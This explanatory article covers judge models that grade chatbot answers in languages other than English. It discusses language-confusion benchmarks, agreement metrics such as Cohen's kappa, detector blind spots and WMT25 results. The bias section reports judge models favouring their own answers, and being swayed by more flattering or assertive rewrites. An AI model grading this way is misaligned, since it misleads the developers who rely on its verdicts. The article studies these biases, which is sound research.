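# Judging open-ended answers in languages other than English with judge models: response language, fluency and factual accuracy

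## What a judge model is asked to decide about an answer

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, a practice researchers usually call LLM-as-a-judge (large language model as a judge). Developers use one because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, and no simple program can grade free-form answers. The practice spread quickly after 2023, mostly for English, and developers have since extended it to Hindi, Swahili, Arabic and many other languages. They often cannot read the answers themselves, so they depend on the judge to check whether an answer is in the language the user asked for, reads well and is factually correct.

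### Five qualities of one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in Swahili about Mount Kilimanjaro, and it replies with three well-formed sentences. The first, "Mlima Kilimanjaro uko nchini Kenya", means that the mountain is in Kenya, but it is in Tanzania. The second, also in Swahili, describes it as the highest mountain in Africa and gives its height as 5,895 metres. The third recommends climbing between June and October, but it is in English, which the user did not ask for.

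Language fidelity means that an answer is in the language, variety and script the user asked for. Here, one sentence in three fails this test. An unintended switch away from what the user asked for, whether for a word, a line or the whole answer, is called language confusion.

The reply does well on fluency, which means grammatical correctness and smooth reading as an educated native speaker would judge them. It would do worse if the chatbot had written "mlima kirefu" instead of "mlima mrefu" ("tall mountain"), because "kirefu" has the prefix of the wrong noun class. Any Swahili speaker would still understand the phrase, so comprehensibility (whether a reader can make out what a text means, whatever its grammar) would hardly suffer. The English sentence is fluent, but a reader who knows no English would not understand it.

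Naturalness is whether a text reads as if a native speaker had written it. A chatbot that described a climb as "kipande cha keki", a word-for-word translation of "a piece of cake", would make no grammatical mistake but would confuse a Swahili reader. Such wording, typical of translated text, is called translationese. Factual accuracy is separate from all of these qualities. An answer can give a mountain's correct height but place it in the wrong country, with both sentences equally fluent.

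Research papers do not separate these terms as clearly. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey, counted more than 27 criteria in use and found that nearly half of the "fluency" ratings measured grammaticality or naturalness. One five-point fluency scale in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) has "incomprehensible" as its lowest grade, which makes comprehensibility part of fluency. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) defines naturalness as the likelihood that a human wrote the text, without mentioning native speakers. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) collects several definitions of fluency, and the default one requires sentences "in accord with common English usage", which is the wrong standard for a prompt that grades Swahili. Two studies that report fluency scores may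 therefore have measured different things, so it helps to check their exact wording before comparing them.

### Why overlap with a reference text works poorly

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a request to describe a mountain has no answer key, because thousands of different replies would be good. The older method was to have a person write a reference answer and count the words and word sequences that the model's answer shares with it. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known scores of this type. Replacing "Tanzania" with "Kenya" in the Kilimanjaro reply makes it wrong but barely changes the score, because only one word is different. A correct reply about the mountain's glaciers and forests may score badly because it shares few words with a reference about its height.

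*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) gives an English example in which an unrelated answer got a higher ROUGE-L score than the human reference answer. For a question about shielding electronics, the human answer scored 18.6, while a randomly chosen answer to a question about fast lanes and slow lanes scored 19.4. The answer from the paper's own system scored 19.0, although people preferred the human answers in 68 to 72 percent of side-by-side tests.

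The problem persists with newer models. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters on 11,528 Reddit questions, using the community's replies as references. BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, ranged only from 21.1 to 22.6 percent across the five models, and answers shuffled to the wrong questions still averaged 16.6 percent. Word overlap therefore distinguished real answers from shuffled ones but barely distinguished the models from each other. The judge models Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B separated real from shuffled answers very clearly, but they too separated the five models only weakly.

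### What the judge receives and returns

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) describes a judge prompt with three parts: a role ("you are an assistant who evaluates answers"), a rubric (written criteria that define what each grade means), and an output format. The developer adds the user's question and the answer, and sometimes a source text or a reference answer. Fu and Liu wrote their instructions in English and inserted the name of the answer's language. Their judges returned a short justification and then a verdict, which was "correct" or "incorrect" in one version and a grade from 1 to 5 in another.

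The best-known template comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its assessment briefly, and then give a single score from 1 to 10. The list doesn't include response language or fluency. If the Kilimanjaro reply got a 6 under this prompt, the developer couldn't tell whether the judge had deducted points for the error about Kenya, the English sentence, brevity, or some combination. Grading each quality separately would make it possible to tell.

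Without a source or reference answer, a judge model has only its own knowledge to rely on when it assesses accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem first and then included its solution in the prompt as a reference, failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

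### Grading one answer or comparing two

In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie; some versions have it grade both. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs, forty make 780), while pointwise grades may miss small differences and tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

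Which is more trustworthy? Recent results point in different directions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 English-language judgments from a panel that included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One judge may have a standing liking for a particular model's answers that another judge does not share, and more questions will not average this out, since the liking returns with every question. The reliability of a ranking by a single judge therefore has a ceiling:

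σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

σ_s² is the score variance from real differences between the models, and σ_sj² is the variance from judges scoring particular models differently. The ceiling on MT-Bench, a set of English chat questions, was 0.798 for pointwise scoring with six current judges and 0.986 for pairwise comparison.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, made the opposite recommendation. They rewrote the answer that a judge had liked less to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. With Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models as judges, this flipped about 35 percent of pairwise preferences but only 9 percent of those derived from absolute scores. The two findings are compatible because Anand measured whether judges rank models alike, while Tripathi and colleagues measured whether irrelevant style can change a verdict. Judges that all favor confident prose would rank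 models alike and still be easily swayed by style.

Pairwise comparison also cannot show that both answers failed, because it only picks the better of the two. If both answers to the Swahili question are entirely in English, one of them still wins.

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as coming first. In Anand's pairwise data, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The size of the bias varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a great deal in Qwen 3 8B. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

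Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded repetitions of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, so this bias seems to have shrunk considerably in English.

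Self-preference, as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it, is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above others that human readers consider equally good. Its size is disputed. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that judges often pick their own wrong answer because the question is too hard for them. After correcting for this, they found that about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found the bias even with yes/no criteria that a program can verify, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points on a medical benchmark relative to a panel of judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding who wrote each answer removed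 only about eight percent of the effect.

### Measuring agreement with people

The case for judge models rests on their agreement with human raters. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models to 80 English questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent between two humans. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent.

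Raw percentages of this kind can mislead, because two raters will agree fairly often by luck. Suppose a human and a judge model each check 100 answers for one thing only, whether the answer is in Swahili throughout. Each passes 90 and fails 10, though not quite the same ones: both pass 84, both fail 4, and they disagree on 12. Their raw agreement is 0.88. But two raters who each passed 90 percent of answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

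κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. Now take a program that passes every answer unread. It agrees with the human on 90 answers, two more than the judge model did, and its kappa is exactly 0.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. On the MT-Bench votes, Norman and colleagues found a raw agreement of 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6 but a kappa of 0.49, and the other 20 judges showed similar gaps. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, which probably widens the gap somewhat. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both extend the correction to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered scales, counting a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against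 a 5.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If humans give three answers 5, 4 and 3 and the judge gives them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is perfect even though none of the scores match. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, also reports the average size of the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores.

Agreement between a judge model and humans also depends on what the researchers compared. They can compare the grades of single answers (item-level agreement) or the ranking of whole models (system-level agreement). System-level agreement is usually easier to reach because errors on single answers can cancel out, particularly if the models differ a lot. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones.

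### Low-resource languages

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that all of this early validation was in English. Later studies have mostly found judges less reliable in other languages. Many of these studies group languages by the resources available for training models, and call a language low-resource if it has little text or labelled data. Labelled data is text to which people have added information such as translations or grades.

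The most common way of sorting languages by available data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted 2,485 languages into six classes, using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues, LDC and ELRA, and the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Languages | Speakers | Data available | Examples |
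|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili, Zulu |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Hindi, Russian |
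| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both | English, Spanish |

Swahili and Hindi are two classes apart, and a study that reports one average for "non-English" answers hides that difference. But the classes are also rough. When Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Azerbaijani moved from 1 to 4. They also point out that class 1 includes both Gorontalo, with a million native speakers and no support in Google Translate, and Gujarati, with 56 million speakers and support in Google Translate, Facebook and the main multilingual models of the time. A judge model may well read Gujarati far better than Gorontalo, even though both are in class 1.

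## Automatic checks of whether the answer is in the requested language

Language fidelity is the only quality in the Kilimanjaro example that a small program can check without a judge model. A language identifier takes text and returns the name of its language. Identifiers need little compute, and they work on text the developer cannot read. Since 2024, researchers have used them to measure how often models write in the wrong language.

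### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Much of this work builds on the benchmark from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The 2,600 monolingual prompts should be answered in the language they are written in. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and include a request for an answer in one of the other 14 languages.

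The check has two steps. The first splits the answer at line breaks and runs fastText, a free language identifier, on every line of more than four words. If fastText identifies any of these lines as being in another language, the whole answer fails.

The second step looks for stray words. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian answers, it searches for English words from a standard Linux word list, excluding capitalised ones, which are often names or acronyms. In languages that use Latin letters, it searches only for characters from other scripts, such as a Chinese character in a Spanish sentence, so it misses English words in a Spanish answer.

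Pass rates on the line check varied widely between models in 2024. Llama 2 70B passed on 0.3 percent of the Arabic prompts, and Llama 3 70B averaged 46 percent over all 15 languages. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o reached about 99 percent, but when an English prompt asked for another language, Llama 3.1 70B fell to 81 percent and GPT-4o to 92 percent. Marchisio and colleagues cut every answer off at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these figures don't show whether models drift into English later in a long answer.

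### Counting the errors

The benchmark reports three scores:

LPR = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

WPR = answers with no wrong-language line and no wrong-language word / answers with no wrong-language line

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the line-level pass rate (LPR) and the word-level pass rate (WPR). Suppose a model answers 100 Hindi prompts. Ten answers contain a line in English, and 18 of the other 90 contain an English word. LPR is 90/100 = 0.90, WPR is 72/90 = 0.80, and LCPR is about 0.85.

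LCPR is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of its two values, which helps when the higher one is misleading. Marchisio and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English. The one Arabic answer contains no English words, so WPR is 100 percent, but LCPR is only 2 percent. LCPR can still be higher than the share of answers that are free of errors. The Hindi answers have an LCPR of 0.85, but only 72 of the 100 are error-free.

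A second quantity now has the same name. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, a paper on training models out of language confusion, define "word pass rate" as the share of all words that contain only characters of the target language. Their "response pass rate" is the share of answers without any wrong word. If each Hindi answer has 100 words and each of the ten English lines has 20, then 218 of 10,000 words are wrong, and the scores for the same answers look like this:

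| Score | What it counts | Hindi example |
|---|---|---|
| Line-level pass rate (Marchisio and colleagues) | Answers | 0.90 |
| Word-level pass rate (Marchisio and colleagues) | Answers that passed the line check | 0.80 |
| Language confusion pass rate (Marchisio and colleagues) | Harmonic mean of the two rates above | 0.85 |
| Word pass rate (Choo and colleagues) | Words | 0.98 |
| Response pass rate (Choo and colleagues) | Answers | 0.72 |

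The gap between word-level and answer-level results is just as wide in real data. Choo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B and Gemma-3-4B in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the benchmark's monolingual prompts, with English counted as an error, 99.65 percent of the words were in the requested language, but only 83.48 percent of the answers were entirely in that language.

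Counting lines instead of answers changes the score less if a model stays in the wrong language once it has switched. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) found in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* that 36.5 percent of Llama 3 8B's answers passed the line check and 39.9 percent of its lines were in the right language. The two figures are close, so most of the failed answers must have been almost entirely in the wrong language.

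Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a score that takes in the whole mix of languages. Their language confusion entropy is

H = −Σ (1 − p) log p − Σ p log p

where p is the share of lines (or words) in a given language. The first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over the unexpected ones. An expected language adds almost nothing when it fills the answer and a lot when it is nearly absent. With natural logarithms, an answer to a Hindi prompt with 90 percent of its lines in Hindi and 10 percent in English scores 0.24. With the proportions reversed it scores 2.17.

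Across eight models, higher values of the line version of this entropy score went with lower line-level pass rates (correlation −0.83). But when an English prompt asks for Hindi, Chen and colleagues count English as expected too, so their formula gives the same score, 2.08, to an answer that is 90 percent Hindi and one that is 90 percent English. Averaged over many answers to such prompts, the entropy still tracked the pass rate (−0.87). For grading a single answer, the share of lines in the requested language is more useful.

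### Where language detectors fail

Identifiers make few errors on clean text of reasonable length in languages that differ clearly. In *AdaMame*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested Lingua, another free identifier, in 11 languages. It correctly labelled every short mathematics question and 99.2 percent of longer texts. Accuracy on the longer texts was lowest for Russian, at 98.0 percent. The test included Spanish but not its close relative Portuguese, although Portuguese was one of the languages they trained their models in.

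Results from the 2024 benchmark hint that closely related languages can distort these figures. Eight of its models averaged 98.6 percent or more on the monolingual line check, but all eight scored lower in Indonesian, between 92 and 97 percent. Indonesian is very similar to Malay, and fastText may well have labelled some correct Indonesian lines as Malay, which would mean that the detector caused part of the apparent language confusion.

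The checks also miss some errors in short lines. If a model greets a Czech user with the Polish "Dzień dobry" instead of "Dobrý den", the line check skips the greeting because it has only two words, and the word check passes it because both languages use Latin letters. Long lines can also hide errors. The Kilimanjaro reply has two Swahili sentences followed by one in English, and if all three are in one paragraph, they count as one line. An identifier that returns a single label would probably return Swahili, so the reply would pass. Splitting the text into sentences first would catch this error, but it would also produce more short pieces, on which identifiers are less accurate.

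Dialects are even harder to check. The benchmark has one category for Arabic, so an answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, passes even if the user asked for Egyptian Arabic. Some newer test sets are more specific. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended questions written for particular countries and scripts, including Egyptian Arabic and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic. A script check can distinguish the two forms of Serbian, but not Egyptian from Standard Arabic.

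Many people type Hindi in Latin letters. The Hindi words for "were", "I" and "so" are then often spelled "the", "main" and "to", so a search for English words would flag a sentence that is entirely Hindi. A check for Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, would reject the whole sentence, and it would accept an answer in Devanagari even if the user had asked for Latin letters.

Choo and colleagues inspected 10,937 words that their script-based detector had flagged and found only nine false alarms, mostly rare emojis. They put the rate of missed errors at practically zero, because Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, assigns every character to a script. That estimate holds for text in the wrong script, but the detector can miss text in the wrong language if it uses the expected script. Japanese and Chinese share thousands of characters, so a Chinese phrase in a Japanese answer would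 probably pass, as would a Persian word in an Arabic one.

The detector's low rate of false alarms also depends on exceptions for units of measurement, function names, email addresses, web links and words that begin with a capital letter. The last exception correctly allows "Kilimanjaro National Park", but it also allows a stray "However" at the start of a sentence.

No detector can determine whether English loanwords and technical terms should count as errors. Japanese writers, for example, normally write "AI" in Latin letters. Choo and colleagues therefore scored their four models in two ways. On average, 96.7 percent of answers were clean when they ignored English, compared with 63.3 percent when they counted it as an error.

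Neither figure is a good estimate of what users would object to. The strict rule counts "AI" as an error, and the lenient rule passes an answer written entirely in English. The second problem occurs in practice. On prompts that asked in English for another language, 93.7 percent of answers passed the lenient rule, even though about 22 percent of all the words were wrong under the strict one, far too many to be technical terms alone.

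Marchisio and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by removing prompts that asked for code, equations, lists or one-word answers, as well as questions about Western topics whose names might set off the word check. Real users ask for all of these. They also ask in Hindi what an English proverb means, and a good answer has to quote the proverb. A program that checks only the answer cannot distinguish that quotation from a lapse into English, so its error rate is likely to be higher in everyday use than on the benchmark.

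### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the two parts can be in different languages. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, checked the parts separately. They gave models mathematics problems in eight languages, at four levels from school exercises to olympiad questions, and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic, but in all eight languages at least 90 percent of its final answers were in the requested language, even on the hardest problems. A language check on the whole output would fail many answers that look fine to the user, so developers have to remove the reasoning first.

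Smaller models lost the language of the answer as well. The change in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B between the two easiest levels was abrupt:

| Language | Difficulty | Correct answers | Reasoning in the requested language | Answer in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Low | 47.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Bengali | Medium | 50.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Swahili | Low | 4.5% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
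| Swahili | Medium | 35.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The model solved more of the harder problems, probably because it had switched to a language in which it reasons better. An evaluation that measured only correctness, or tested language fidelity only on easy questions, would have missed the problem. Letting the model reason in any language, as long as it answered in the requested one, did not help. At the hardest level, the share of answers in the requested language still fell below 90 percent for six of the eight languages. The three models without a reasoning stage showed no such collapse. These results cover only mathematics and open models of up to 30 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

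Even these figures may be too generous, because the formula assigns one detected language to each text. Ki and colleagues give examples of German, Korean and Japanese reasoning in which the model keeps switching into another language, sometimes mid-sentence. The Japanese example contains both English and Chinese. All three score a perfect 1.0 if the detector reports only the dominant language, but 0 on the language confusion pass rate.

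This weakness matters more when developers use such a score to train models. M-Thinker, an earlier training method, rewards a model when its reasoning matches the language of the question. Ki and colleagues found that 82.0 percent of the reasoning texts from an M-Thinker model mixed languages, compared with 56.7 percent for the model it started from. They argue that a check for the dominant language overlooks this mixing.

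The stricter score, the language confusion pass rate, is easy to misread. Qwen3 4B scored 23.4 percent on one set of mathematics questions, and the *AdaMame* paper describes this as a failure in nearly a quarter of cases. The model did much worse than that, because the score measures passes, not failures.

The stricter score can also miss stray words from languages other than English, because its word check looks only for English in languages with non-Latin scripts. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied about 7,000 reasoning texts from 15 models and found that when reasoning on Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts mixed languages, it was often mostly Chinese. The line check would catch a Chinese line in a Hindi text but miss a single Chinese word, which a script check like that of Choo and colleagues would find.

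It is less clear whether mixed reasoning is a fault. Lin and Jurgens found that answers were more often correct when the reasoning was mainly English, or when the switched words were accurate in meaning, and less often correct when the model switched very frequently. By contrast, Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) found in *UrduBench* that keeping to Urdu went with higher accuracy. Both findings are correlations, but Ki and colleagues changed the training to give more weight to matching the user's language. This raised Qwen3 4B's language confusion pass rate from 87.4 to 90.7 percent but lowered its accuracy from 86.6 to 79.0 percent. Unless users read the reasoning, it makes more sense to grade only the language of the answer.

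### Does a judge model notice the wrong language?

The MT-Bench prompt does not mention response language, so a judge model that uses it would have to detect a wrong-language answer and weigh the error without instructions. The available evidence on this is indirect. Marchisio and colleagues decided against using language models to find stray words from another language because such models had F1 scores of only 79 to 86 in a 2023 study. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) Newer models seem to do better. Lin and Jurgens used Qwen3.5-27B to find reasoning texts that mixed languages, and its labels were right for 94.2 percent of the 140 texts they checked.

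But that model was told to look for mixing, and a judge told to grade something else may well overlook it. Lin and Jurgens also had Qwen3.5-27B rate the fluency of the mixed texts, and it gave high ratings to reasoning on Burmese prompts even though the switched words often had the wrong meaning. Similarly, if a model answers a Czech question in good Polish and the judge is told only to grade naturalness, it could reasonably give the answer a high grade.

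The prompt therefore has to name the language. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, begin their sample judge prompt by asking for a score for a response to "a user's request in Lithuanian". For Egyptian Arabic or Latin-script Serbian, the prompt should also name the variety or script.

The judge also needs a criterion that lets it deduct points for an answer in the wrong language. Kocmi and colleagues had judges grade answers to open-ended questions on instruction following, naturalness and coherence, and an answer in the wrong language clearly fails the first. For summaries of customer reviews, the criteria were faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence. A summary in the wrong language could still be faithful to the reviews and cover all of them. This is a real risk because 86.3 percent of the summaries had to be in a language that none of the reviews used.

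### A score of zero or a separate grade

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that an answer in the wrong language should get zero, however good it is otherwise. They reason that if a user asks for Telugu and gets English, there is no Telugu text to assess, and the user may not understand the answer at all. Marchisio and colleagues go further and fail an answer for a single word in the wrong language because, they say, even one can make the answer hard to understand.

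Giving zero to every answer with a language slip would be too harsh. Under the strict rule of Choo and colleagues, more than a third of their models' answers would get zero, many of them perhaps for a technical term that any reader would accept. The detector's false alarms would also become zeros, which would most affect languages with close relatives. For example, an Indonesian answer that the detector mislabels as Malay would get zero.

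Zeros also make a single overall score, like the one from the MT-Bench prompt, even harder to interpret. A model that averages 4 out of 5 in the right language but gets zero for the 10% of its answers that are in English scores 3.6 overall. A model that always uses the right language but gives mediocre answers can get the same score. In the Bengali results above, a single score would have hidden either the collapse in the use of Bengali or the rise in correct answers.

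Recording language fidelity as a separate grade is safer, with different values for a word, a line or the whole answer in the wrong language. The judge can still grade the facts in an English answer to a Swahili question, so the developer can see whether the model got them right. To rank models by usefulness, the developer can then count answers entirely in the wrong language as failures, after a speaker of the requested language has checked a sample of those the detector flagged.

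## Judges compared with native speakers

A language identifier cannot measure whether a Swahili answer reads well or does what the user asked. To test whether a judge model can, researchers have native speakers and the judge grade the same answers, then compare the grades. This is the most direct test of a judge, but it is expensive, so the samples are often small.

### Comparisons from 2024

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's scores with about 20,000 human judgments in eight languages. The texts came from three writing tasks and were graded on five properties, including linguistic acceptability, content quality and hallucination. GPT-4 tended to score too high. They urged the most caution for lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script, and advised developers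 to calibrate the judge against native speakers of these languages first.

*METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared three judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2, on summaries in ten languages. GPT-4's grades came closest to those of native speakers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did poorly. The judges' written reasons often differed from the reasons people gave, so a matching grade did not mean that it was based on the same faults.

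*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) was much larger, with 90,000 human and 30,000 machine evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Humans and the GPT-based judge agreed fairly well when they compared two answers, but less when they graded one answer at a time, notably in Bengali and Odia. The judge also favoured answers from its own family of models.

Newer models have replaced all of these judges, but later studies have still had to deal with generous grades, unreliable grades for single answers, and weaker results in some languages.

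### How WMT25 collected its human ratings

In 2025, the organisers of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, tested 13 judge models. Kocmi and colleagues wanted questions that people in each country might really ask, because many multilingual test sets are translated from English and lean towards code and mathematics. Three of the organisers wrote a small pool of English questions, two language models proposed more, and the organisers edited the results into a set of 100. They left a gap to fill in later wherever a question mentioned a language or country, so a request for an idiom became a request for a Czech idiom in the Czech version and a Hindi one in the Hindi version.

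Four models then wrote candidate versions for 19 other combinations of language, script and country. The organisers compared these with Google Translate's output and discarded any that differed too much from it, mainly to catch models that had answered the question instead of translating it. Native speakers edited the remaining versions to make them sound natural.

People graded about 7,400 answers from 16 models to 46 of these questions in ten languages. Kocmi and colleagues left out the other questions partly because some drew very long answers, so the ratings provide little evidence about how judges handle long texts.

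Each answer got three grades from 1 to 7, for instruction following, naturalness and coherence. On the naturalness scale, a 7 means fluent text that a native speaker might have written, and a 5 means noticeable slips that hardly hinder understanding. A 3 means text with several grammatical errors that takes effort to understand, and a 1 means text that is incomprehensible or in the wrong language. The naturalness grade therefore combines naturalness, fluency, comprehensibility and use of the right language, and a low grade does not show which of them was the problem.

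The judges received the same rubrics as the human raters, one criterion at a time, and returned only a number. All 13 judges were also among the 16 models under test, so each graded its own answers, which could have introduced self-preference bias.

The human grades were high and close together. GPT-4.1 came first with an average of 6.13 and Mistral 7B last with 4.27, but the top ten models were within 0.26 points of each other. Every model got its lowest average for naturalness.

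### Two measures of agreement

Kocmi and colleagues measured system-level agreement by pairwise accuracy. They averaged each model's grades and checked, for every pair of models, whether the judge put the two in the same order as people did. The sixteen models made 120 pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both scored 0.95, which means each put about six pairs in the wrong order. Mistral 7B scored 0.55, compared with the 0.50 expected by chance.

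Some of those 120 pairs are easy to order. A judge that ordered every pair involving one of the six weakest models correctly but guessed among the top ten would get 75 pairs right, plus about half of the other 45, for a score of 0.81. DeepSeek V3 (0.85) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.83) scored only slightly higher. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 must also have ordered most of the pairs among the top ten correctly.

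Item-level agreement needs a measure that allows for ties, because people often give two answers the same grade on a seven-point scale. Kocmi and colleagues took all the answers to one question in one language and compared them two at a time:

pairwise accuracy with ties = (pairs that both put in the same order + pairs that both grade equal) / all pairs

They then averaged the result over all questions. Suppose three models answer the same question. A person grades the answers 6, 6 and 4, and the judge grades them 7, 6 and 4:

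| Pair | Person | Judge | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Equal (6, 6) | A is better (7, 6) | No |
| A and C | A is better (6, 4) | A is better (7, 4) | Yes |
| B and C | B is better (6, 4) | B is better (6, 4) | Yes |

The judge gets two of three pairs right, for a score of 0.67, although its grades differ from the person's by only one point in total. A judge that gave 3, 3 and 1 would score a perfect 1.0, because the measure depends only on the order of the grades, not on how high they are. A judge that gave 7 to all three answers would get one pair right and score 0.33.

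The best judges scored 0.57 on this measure, averaged over the three criteria. Many of the mismatches may be like the one between A and B, so this score does not mean that the judges reversed the human preference in 43 percent of pairs. The chance level depends on how often people gave equal grades, so it is not 0.50 here. If they did so in 40 percent of pairs, for example, a judge that always gave a 7 would score 0.40, and one that chose "better" or "worse" at random would score 0.30.

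The table shows the results for some of the judges, together with those from a second task, summarising customer reviews:

| Judge | Open questions: ranking models | Open questions: single answers | Summaries: ranking models | Summaries: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.56 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
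| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Large judges were much better than small ones at ranking models. On the open questions, no judge with 32 billion parameters or fewer scored above 0.73. The gap was narrower for single answers, because even the large judges did not do well.

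All 13 judges had their lowest item-level score on naturalness, where Claude 4 Sonnet did best, at 0.55. Judges may be worse at assessing whether a text sounds native than whether it follows instructions. But human grades for naturalness also varied more between models, which probably meant fewer ties, and the number of ties affects the item-level score.

### Why a judge can rank models well and grade answers badly

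A simple calculation shows how far errors on single answers can cancel out. Suppose that each of model A's answers deserves 0.3 points more than model B's answer to the same question. Suppose also that the judge's grades are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The probability that A gets the higher average over n questions is

P = Φ(0.3 × √n / (1.5 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio of the true gap to the noise into a probability.

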